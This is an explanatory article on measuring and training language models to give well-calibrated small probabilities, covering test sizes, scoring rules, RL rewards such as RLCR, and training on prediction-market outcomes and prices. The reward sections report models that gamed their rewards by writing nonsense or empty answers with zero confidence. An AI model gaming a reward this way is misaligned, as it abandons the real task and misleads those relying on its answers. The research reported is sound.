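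A formula fitted to a model's past forecasts may do better than a fixed one, but the fit may not carry over to other kinds of questions. When the AIA developers fitted their correction to other questions from the same ForecastBench set, the Brier score was 0.1071, slightly better than with the fixed value. Fitting it to a different set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, which was worse than with the fixed value. Fitting any formula near 0 also requires events that happened despite forecasts near 0, and these are scarce.

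### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model gives *n* independent events a very low chance and none of them happens. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − *r*)^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, this must be no more than 5%, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*.

This comes to 299 questions for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Nel's test had 300 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability below 10% on only 36 of them.

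Even with 299 questions, an accurate model can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one event happens, and the test then fails to show that the rate is below 1%. With 473 questions, the test can allow one event and still support the same conclusion, so an accurate model passes 92% of the time at that true rate.

Measuring a rate takes far more data than showing that it is low. The typical relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, so reducing it to 20% takes about 25 events. At a rate of 0.1%, that requires about 25,000 questions.

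#### Linked questions

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, which they rarely are. The 1,610 questions about traded markets in the AIA test came from only 322 markets, because the developers asked about each market on five dates. All five forecasts for a market share one outcome. If none of the events had happened, the upper limit on the event rate would have been about 0.9%, not the 0.2% that 1,610 independent questions would give.

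In general, if questions come in groups of *m* and the correlation between outcomes in a group is *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth roughly

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,610 questions would be worth about 900. Overlapping periods have a similar effect. Jev made 88 weekly forecasts of whether the stock index would be lower four weeks later, but they cover only about 22 separate four-week periods.

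Rare events are especially likely to be linked in hidden ways. A thousand questions about coups, defaults and border closures may look unrelated in a quiet year, but a single war can cause dozens of them to resolve Yes. Testing over several years therefore helps more than adding questions about the same month.

### Finding a tenfold error

Even a large relative error near 0 can have little effect on ordinary calibration error. If a model estimates 1% when the chance is 0.1%, its estimate is ten times too high, but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points. If a tenth of the questions have this gap, they add 0.09 points to the overall calibration error. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's overall calibration error on KalshiBench was 12 points.

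The mistake can also disappear completely when a test puts all forecasts below 10% in one group. Suppose a model makes 2,000 such forecasts:

| Forecast | Questions | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 41 |
| Both together | 2,000 | 51 | 51 |

The combined group looks perfectly calibrated, although events given a 0.1% chance happened ten times as often as forecast. Groups spaced by powers of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, separate the two kinds of forecast. Within each group, the ratio of actual to expected events is more informative than the difference. The same groups work for favorites if the test uses the probability that the event won't happen.

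The log score also reveals the error. On the thousand forecasts of 0.1%, the model's total log score is 14 points worse than if it had said 1%, while its total Brier penalty is only 0.08 higher. *Is Capability a Liability?* recommends the log score for this reason. Its other recommendations include turning a forecast of a quantity, such as the number of infections, into a series of yes-or-no questions with increasing thresholds, and computing a Brier score for each.

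Errors in the recorded outcomes also matter. If one in a thousand questions is resolved incorrectly, 3,000 questions about events that never happen will still produce about three apparent events. Such a test has so few recorded events that researchers can check each one by hand.

Researchers can test a model without waiting for outcomes by asking questions whose true probability is known. For example, the probability that four fair dice all show six is 1 in 1,296, or 0.077%. If a model gives 0.8%, researchers can see from that one answer that its estimate is about ten times too high. Detecting an error of that size from real events would take hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers can make the task less obvious by describing a fictional factory's failure records or simulating a small economy, as long as they know the true probability.

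Evaluators need a way to score estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. The log score's penalty for an estimate of exactly 0 can be unlimited, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of proper scores, called Shifted-Power Bregman loss, that keeps this penalty finite. Users can also choose to penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

A model that calculates dice odds correctly might still misjudge the chance of a coup, because forecasting real events also requires choosing the right evidence and comparison cases. Questions with known odds can separate these two skills. If a model answers 1% when the true chance is 1 in 1,296, the problem is partly in how it calculates or reports small numbers. If it gets such questions right but gives 1% to real events that happen 0.1% of the time, the problem is more likely in how it judges the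 events.

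## Training models with scoring rules

Scoring rules can be used to train models as well as grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. If the reward includes a proper scoring rule, the model should get the highest average reward by reporting an honest probability.

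In most of this research, the model answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right, rather than forecasting an event. The model therefore chooses the claim that its probability is about, which someone forecasting the prime minister's exit can't do.

### Why a correctness-only reward encourages guessing

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

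This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether that confidence was high or low. After Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. It looked well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions, but only because about 90% of its answers there happened to be right.

### Adding the squared error to the reward

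Damani and colleagues' alternative is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and pays 1 if it is right, minus the squared error of *q*:

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer
- −*q*² for a wrong answer

A right answer given with certainty earns 1, and a wrong one given with certainty loses 1. At zero confidence, both earn nothing. The average reward is

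*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

If the model is honest, the last term is zero and *p*² remains. An honest model scores 0.09 on average for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, so finding the better answer raises its score.

The reward for correctness is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the model only for low squared error, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which was perfectly calibrated because none of the answers were correct.

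The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 math problems. They tested each version on questions like those it was trained on and on unfamiliar kinds.

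| Training | Accuracy, similar | Calibration error, similar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But its average error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 to 25 percentage points, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 100%.

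The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Why the log score can reward a wrong answer

Replacing the squared error with the log score gives a reward of 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest model then earns *p* − *H*(*p*) on average, where

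*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 50%.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, squared error | Average reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log score, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative average reward, so the model does better by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence, which scores zero. At a stated confidence of 1%, the model loses 3.6 points if its answer is right and only 0.01 if it is wrong.

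Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a simple game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. Trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. But the log score did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07.

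The failure does occur on ordinary questions. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
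| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 5.3 × correctness plus log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared error makes the average reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. Consistent with this, the model gave up more often on hard questions than on easy ones, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. On difficult math problems, both the doubled squared error and the plain log score drove accuracy to almost zero. On an easier math set, the log score lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 percentage points, so a model doesn't always learn to give up.

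### The condition for accuracy and calibration

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards avoid this problem. Let *f*(*q*) be the payment for a right answer and *g*(*q*) the payment for a wrong one. If the rule is proper and the model is honest, its average reward changes with *p* at the rate

*f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*).

Better answers therefore never lower the reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level *p*. With the squared error, a right answer earns 2*p* more than a wrong one, and 2*p* is never negative. With the log score, the difference is 1 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below about 27%.

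Their theorem fits the picture of a scoring rule as a bundle of bets. Here the contracts pay $1 if the model's answer is right, and the model buys every one priced below its stated confidence. With *w*(*t*) contracts at price *t*, the payments are

*f*(*q*) = *f*₀ + ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*)(1 − *t*) d*t* and

*g*(*q*) = *g*₀ − ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*)*t* d*t*.

A smooth reward encourages both honesty and good answers if and only if it has this form, the number of contracts is never negative, and *f*₀ is at least as large as *g*₀. If there are contracts at every price, honesty is also the only best policy. RLCR has 2 contracts at every price, and its *f*₀ and *g*₀ are both 0. A correctness-only reward has no contracts and an *f*₀ of 1, so it never favors a worse answer, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states.

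The log score fails because its payment for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. No finite bonus for correctness can make up for that. Setting a minimum confidence *ε* solves the problem if correctness also has a weight of at least

ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*).

The required weight is 4.6 for a minimum of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 13.8 for one in a million. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 5.3, enough for a minimum of 1/203, or about 0.5%. Accuracy recovered, as the last row of the table shows.

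A larger weight makes the calibration part a smaller share of the total reward. Suppose the minimum is 0.1% and the reward is rescaled so that a confident right answer still earns 1. Stating 1% instead of 0.1% then lowers the reward by 0.00098 on average. That is a seventh of the reduction under the plain log score, but still 12 times the reduction under the squared error.

#### Putting the precision near 100%

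The log score causes trouble only at low confidence. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that gives a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Like the log score, it has an unlimited penalty for false certainty, but both rewards are zero when *q* = 0, so the hybrid meets the condition without a cutoff.

This could suit rare events, because a model asked whether the prime minister will leave can answer No with 99.9% confidence. If 99.9% is the true chance of No, stating 99% instead worsens the model's expected score by 0.0067 under the hybrid and by 0.000081 under the squared error.

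In practice, the hybrid was harder to train with. On the difficult math set, training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easiest questions, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward. The hybrid also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, and models trained with it tended to be less confident than those trained with the squared error. For a model that answers No, lower confidence means a higher estimate for the rare event.

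The log score is enough to train a forecaster that only has to give the probability of a fixed event, with no added reward for correctness. The forecaster can't choose an easier event, so it gets the best expected score by reporting its belief.

#### Why a linear reward isn't enough

Fang and colleagues compare a log rule with a linear one in their work on REHEARSE, a training method, and mistakenly describe the linear rule as strictly proper. No rule that is linear in stated confidence can be strictly proper, for the same reason as with the linear score for events. If a model states confidence *q* and its reward is *q* for a right answer and −*q* for a wrong one, its average reward is (2*p* − 1)*q*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. A model that is 51% sure therefore maximizes its average reward by stating 100%.

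### Rewards based on when to answer

Wu and colleagues asked instead how sure a model should be before it answers at all. Their first reward gave the model a threshold *t* and scored a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering raises the expected score only if *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

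This worked badly. The model hardly responded to the threshold and declined too many questions even when mistakes carried no penalty. The penalties also vary widely, since a mistake loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise from drawing a random threshold for each question.

They then asked the model for a confidence *q* and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds. If every threshold is equally likely, this average is the RLCR reward, which is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces their capped log score. At the cutoff, this score gives zero reward for both right and wrong answers, so it meets Tan and colleagues' condition above the cutoff.

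Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on math. On 100 very hard math problems, the squared-error version had a calibration error of 0.177 and the log version 0.174, compared with 0.560 for correctness-only training. On two easier competitions, the squared-error version was slightly better calibrated than the log version. Differences between the two versions are weak evidence about the scores themselves, because the researchers used a different training algorithm for the log version.

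They also tried reading the confidence from the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training. Its error was only 0.061 on the very hard math problems, but 0.665 on unfamiliar factual questions, worse than the squared-error version's 0.459.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee ask the model for two numbers: *q*, its confidence in the answer, and *r*, its confidence in the reasoning. They start with the RLCR reward and subtract

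- *λ*₁(*q* − *r*)² if the answer is right
- *λ*₂*r*² if the answer is wrong

The idea is that a model shouldn't assign high confidence to an answer if it assigns low confidence to the reasoning behind it. Lee and Lee trained two models on math and compared them with RLCR.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
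| Qwen2.5-7B, similar | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar | 46.0% | 47.3% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, similar | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | 51.0% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

These gains come at a price in theory, because the extra penalties make it best to understate *q*. If the model also chooses the best *r*, its best answer confidence is *p*/(1 + *K*), where

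*K* = *λ*₁*λ*₂*p*(1 − *p*)/(*λ*₁*p* + *λ*₂(1 − *p*)).

With both weights at 1, a model that is right half the time should report 40%. The effect is tiny near zero, where a 1% chance becomes 0.99%, but not near 100%, where a 99% chance becomes 98.0% and a 99.9% chance becomes 99.8%. At that end, the implied chance of being wrong roughly doubles. If the model has answered No to a rare event, the event therefore looks about twice as likely as the model's own estimate. This resembles the favorite-longshot bias in markets.

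A small push toward lower confidence can still help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, which may be why the measured errors fell. But incentives don't explain the whole result, because the version with only the penalty for wrong answers had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar questions, 0.15, even though its formula gives no incentive to change *q*.

### Training on the probabilities directly

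Reinforcement learning tries out responses and rewards them, which introduces chance into the training. When a model picks its confidence from a fixed list, the training can score every option at once. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) have the model answer a question and then read its token probabilities for each confidence from 0 to 100%. If *u*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*%, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

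Σ *u*ᵢ(*z* − *i*/100)².

The penalty is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. A single graded answer can adjust the model's probabilities for all 101 percentages. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four GPUs.

On HotpotQA, training reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. All three were trained with the same proper scoring rule, so a proper rule alone doesn't ensure that a model learns to report its probabilities honestly. The Llama model's average error also fell on four unfamiliar datasets, from 0.23 to 0.13.

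In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) go further and use a small model that writes no text. It reads a document and returns a probability for each option on a list, such as the offices that might handle a letter from a court. They train it on documents with known labels, using the sum of the log score and the Brier score, or a close variant of that sum.

They justify this with a short calculation. Suppose a model picks option *a* with probability *p*ₐ and receives a reward of *c*ₐ − *p*ₐ, where *c*ₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. On average, reinforcement learning then changes the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score, but by half as much. When the right option is known, direct training achieves the same goal without the noise of random picks. Reinforcement learning is needed when the trainer learns only whether the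 model's pick was right.

The outcome of a past event is known and doesn't depend on the model's forecast, so a model that outputs only a probability can be trained directly on its score. If the model writes out its reasoning first, training still has to sample that reasoning and reward it.

Antunes and colleagues include the log score because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the Brier score because it is bounded, which limits the influence of wrong labels. The sum of the two is still unbounded because the log score is. An early version of their model agreed with an existing language-model classifier on 91% of legal documents held out of training, but this doesn't show whether its probabilities were calibrated.

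### Chances below 1%

The main calibration results from Damani, Tan, Wu, Li, Lee and their colleagues don't show whether these methods work below 1%, because none of them reports separately how often answers with a stated confidence under 1% were right. Damani's and Tan's groups sort confidence into ten bands, so 0.1% and 9% fall into the same one. A very low confidence in these tests also means that the model's best answer is almost certainly wrong, rather than that an event in the world is unlikely.

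One of Wu and colleagues' tests comes closer, because right answers were rare in it. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, their squared-error model was right only 5.8% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.459, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 52%. Its Brier score was 0.341, while stating 5.8% for every answer would have scored 0.055. Wu and colleagues note that the model's calibration was similar to that of some much larger models. Even so, it had not learned to give low probabilities to answers that were unlikely to be right.

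#### Small rewards and few events

Training on squared error gives a rare-event forecast many small pushes down and a few large pushes up. At a forecast of 0.1%, the push is 0.002 down when the event doesn't happen and 1.998 up when it does. If the true chance is also 0.1%, the pushes cancel on average, with 999 down for each one up.

The balance holds only on average. If ConfTuner's 2,000 training questions were all about events with a 0.1% chance, there would be a 14% chance that none of them happened. Training would then only push the model's estimates down, and it would learn to output 0. Even with 20,000 questions, as many as Damani and colleagues took from HotpotQA, only about 20 of the events would have happened at the same 0.1% chance.

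A common step in reinforcement learning can remove this balance. Many algorithms compare the responses to one question and divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so that every question counts about equally. Suppose a model writes two forecasts, 0.1% and 1%, for each of 100 events that have a 1% chance, and one of the events happens. The 0.1% forecast earns 0.0001 more reward on each of the 99 events that don't happen, and the 1% forecast earns 0.018 more on the one that does, so the correct forecast of 1% earns more in total. The division makes all these differences the same size, so the 0.1% forecast gets the higher total and training pushes the model toward 0.

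Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division. Damani et al. thought this might help the model learn from examples where its confidence was extremely wrong. Based on the arithmetic, leaving it out appears to be necessary for rare events.

The log score's extra weight near 0 makes small errors easier to correct, but it doesn't supply more events to learn from.

#### Adding rare cases and correcting for them

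One way to get more events is to include a larger share of them in training than occurs in reality, then correct the model's odds:

new odds = old odds × (real base odds)/(training base odds).

If 10% of the training cases are events but only 0.1% of real cases are, correcting for the difference changes a forecast of 10% to 0.1% and a forecast of 50% to 0.9%. Antunes and colleagues make this kind of correction to the probability of "none of these", which may be the right option more or less often in use than in training. The formula is exact if the evidence for events and non-events looks the same in training and in use. For coups or market crashes, the real base rate is uncertain, and doubling the assumed rate roughly doubles every small forecast.

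Antunes and colleagues also limit how far the recalibration formula can adjust a model's forecasts. Without a limit, if the model gets every case in the calibration data right, the best-fitting formula makes it completely certain. The same problem can arise with a set of rare-event forecasts in which none of the events happened, because the data alone would support lowering every forecast to 0.

Training on artificial cases with known probabilities could avoid the shortage of rare events. Antunes and colleagues' design accepts a probability distribution as the training target, so a model could learn from a target of 0.1% instead of an outcome of 0 or 1. One such example would give the model information that would otherwise take thousands of outcomes to provide, though skill with known odds may not carry over to real events.

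#### Confidence scales that stop too early

ConfTuner uses whole percentages, so 0% is the best report for any chance below 0.5%. Li and colleagues also consider a ten-point scale from 0 to 9, on which 0 is the best report for any chance below about 5.6%. Tan and colleagues use answers from 0 to 100 and convert them to probabilities, with the lowest answer meaning about 0.5%. They prove that under their suitable rewards, the best report is one of the two values on either side of the true chance. If the true chance is below the lowest value, the best report is the lowest value, so the model would give 0.1% and 0.01% the same number.

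Words are even coarser, and when Li and colleagues asked their Llama model for high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage, it became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR allows any number between 0 and 1, but when the true probability is 0.001, answering 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the expected reward by only 0.000081. A scale with steps such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would give the model distinct answers to choose from, but it would need a reward like the log score, with a cutoff below the smallest step, to make the choice matter.

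## Training on real outcomes, market prices or trading profit

A model trained only to judge its own answers has not been trained to forecast events, such as whether the prime minister will leave office. Prediction markets have thousands of questions about such events, with deadlines and settlement rules. A trainer can reward the model for matching the outcome, for matching the market price, or for the profit its forecasts would have earned.

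### Training on settled outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter open model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and then gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if it gave no valid probability. It was trained on each question once, in chronological order. In a larger run, the researchers added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

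The test set was 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Both trained models in the table come from the larger run, but each was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
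| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax version beat o1, a reasoning model that is probably at least ten times larger. But the market price was still ahead by 0.039, more than the 0.025 that the model had gained from training.

Later projects trained larger models. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. The model's average log score on new questions rose from −0.43 to −0.38, slightly better than the best general models in the comparison. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score.

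Mantic's model describes how likely the event is to happen at different times, and a program uses this to calculate the probability that it happens before the deadline. This could help with rare events, because a model that predicts something will happen about once in 1,000 years implies a yearly chance of about 0.1% without having to write such a small number.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. They scored every forecast against the final outcome, so 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks. Their Brier score adds up the errors on all possible outcomes, with a maximum of 2. Training lowered it from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events, but only to 0.668 with one date per event. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Given the same articles, the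 trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while the articles it found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

Rare events stay just as scarce, because all the forecasts of one event share its outcome.

### Keeping the answers out

Training on past events works only if the model can't have seen the outcomes before it forecasts them. Researchers therefore use questions that settled after the model's original training data end, and they hide later news from the model.

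A subtler leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose someone collects settled contracts in October. A contract on whether a prime minister will leave by December 31 will have settled by October only if the prime minister has already left, so every such contract in the collection settled Yes. A model trained on them would learn that these exits are common.

Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also made every test forecast after the last training question had settled, and used OpenAI's o3 to flag headlines that revealed later information. They describe the closing-date rule only for the test questions, so their training questions may still have overstated how often events happen early.

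Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, separates training and test questions by date and drops events that were open on the dividing date. It also keeps each event's contracts together on one side of the split and leaves market prices out of the prompt. With these rules, training lowered GLM-5.3's Brier score on later questions from 0.205 to 0.153. A constant forecast equal to the share of training questions that settled as Yes would have scored 0.229.

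Live questions are safer still. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and rewards them once the outcomes are known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that finished training by August 25, 2026, and is tested only on Polymarket contracts opened from August 31 onward.

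### Noise in the outcomes

Outcomes match the true probability on average if the platform settles contracts correctly, but a single outcome provides little information about a small probability. For an event with a 0.1% chance, the label is either 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise in an artificial test that used school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One small model learned from the correct numbers. Another learned from random outcomes, so an answer of 30 became a Yes with a 30% chance and a No otherwise. After 512 problems, the model that learned from numbers was right about 75% of the time, and the model that learned from outcomes about 65%. A model rewarded only for correctly formatting its answer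 reached about 67.5%.

On real settled questions, Levy's models ended up answering 50% to everything. But Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that the training method, GRPO, had weakened these results. GRPO normally divides differences in reward by their standard deviation.

Ye and colleagues worked out how this division distorts a proper score. With large groups of responses, it has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores the responses would get under that outcome. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around *x* and the reward is the Brier score. The scores then vary (1 − *x*)/*x* times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so training aims for

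target odds = true odds × *x*/(1 − *x*).

If the model correctly forecasts 1%, the target is about 0.01%, and it keeps falling as the model follows it.

Turtel and colleagues found that with the division and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One was a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, the share in those ranges fell to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made forecasts too extreme, but it hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

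Removing the division corrects the target but doesn't reduce the noise. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reduced it by replacing each outcome with a frequency. The model estimated a team's chance of winning during an American football game, and its reward depended on how often teams in similar situations had won. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way became as well calibrated as the betting market, whereas training on single outcomes failed. The method works well for football because it has a long record of similar situations, but most coups have few close precedents.

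Wrong settlements distort outcome labels as well as prices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that forecasting the true probability no longer gives the best expected log score when labels contain such errors. It warns that these errors can dominate the score if many questions have probabilities near 0 or 1.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a training set that includes only Polymarket questions priced between 10 and 90 cents. Training on it gives a model almost no practice with rare events.

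### Training on the market price

A market price is available before the event is decided, and it gives a percentage instead of a 0 or 1. Levy used the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions as the correct answers. With a price of *P* and a forecast of *x*, the reward was

*P* ln *x* + (1 − *P*) ln(1 − *x*).

This reward is the average log score if the event's true chance is the market price *P*, so the best forecast is the price. On the last 128 questions, the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from −1.66 at the start of training to −0.42 at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training, scored −0.62. Because the test also treated prices as the truth, it shows that the small model learned to predict prices but doesn't show whether it became better at predicting events.

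Training on market prices can make a model greatly overestimate the chance of rare events. Suppose a one-year contract pays $1 if an event with a 0.1% chance happens. If buyers of No want a 4% return for locking up their money, Yes can trade at 3.9 cents. A model trained on that price learns to predict 3.9%. Across 1,000 such events, it would predict 39 occurrences, when one would happen on average. Training on more contracts like this would make the model's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.1%.

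The model could also make the same error on events that have no market. With the same true chance and required return, the price of Yes on a one-month contract can rise only to about 0.4 cents before No becomes attractive. From the prices of many such pairs of short and long contracts, the model could learn that a longer deadline adds several percentage points of risk when it adds almost none.

*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, an essay by a developer who switched from market prices to real outcomes as the training target, reports that training on prices was fast and stable, but the skill carried over poorly to other kinds of questions. The developer suspects that the model learned to look for forecasts online, which works only for events that many people discuss.

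### Correcting prices before training

A trainer can try to remove the bias first. A common recalibration formula has two parameters:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

This is the logarithmic form of Le's formula from earlier, with *a* = ln *c*. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that when *a* is 0, it becomes a formula Karmarkar proposed in 1978, which leaves probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged.

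The parameters need to vary with the subject and the time left. A more flexible curve that Le fitted to Kalshi prices converts a price of 75 cents to a probability of 88.6% for politics but 69.1% for weather. Le left out prices below 5 cents.

Even with the right parameters for its subject, this formula can't correct for the cost of locked-up money. If *a* is 0, a *b* of about 2.16 turns the 3.9-cent price into 0.1%. On the same assumptions, a one-year event with a 1% chance can trade at 4.8 cents. The formula turns that price into 0.16%, less than a sixth of the true chance.

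If the required return *r* is known, the correct adjustment for a contract that trades at its price floor is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 + *r*)^*T*,

where *T* is the number of years until settlement. It recovers both chances exactly, but it is very sensitive to *r*. If the real return is 4% and we assume 3.5%, the 0.1% chance looks like 0.6%.

A contract that is sure to fail could reveal the cost of waiting directly. The contract on the return of Jesus Christ in 2025 came close to this. If the sure-to-fail contract costs *P*₀ and settles on the same date, on the same platform and under the same interest rules, then

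*q* = (*P* − *P*₀)/(1 − *P*₀).

At a 4% return, its price is 3.85 cents, while the contract with a 0.1% chance costs 3.94 cents. The formula gives 0.1% without needing *r*. Gebele and Matthes use a similar adjustment, based on the returns from nearly certain contracts.

This calculation depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a cent. If both contracts trade in whole cents, they cost the same and the estimated chance is 0. Joke trades, rewards for posting offers or traders needing cash elsewhere can move either price by more than that. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing that a 4-cent price could be almost entirely compensation for waiting than for distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance.

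Tests of simpler corrections have been disappointing:

- Qiu and Qiu fitted a smooth curve to Polymarket weather prices up to May 2026 and tested it in July. The average log penalty fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of their three scores improved significantly.
- For Polymarket's basketball contracts, *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* reports that a flexible correction raised the Brier score from 0.2034 to 0.2044 in a later season.
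- *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a correction based on only 178 settled markets. The largest gap was among 33 contracts priced at about 25 cents, of which 12% won. That is only 1.7 standard errors from the price, even before allowing for the fact that it was the largest gap in ten groups.

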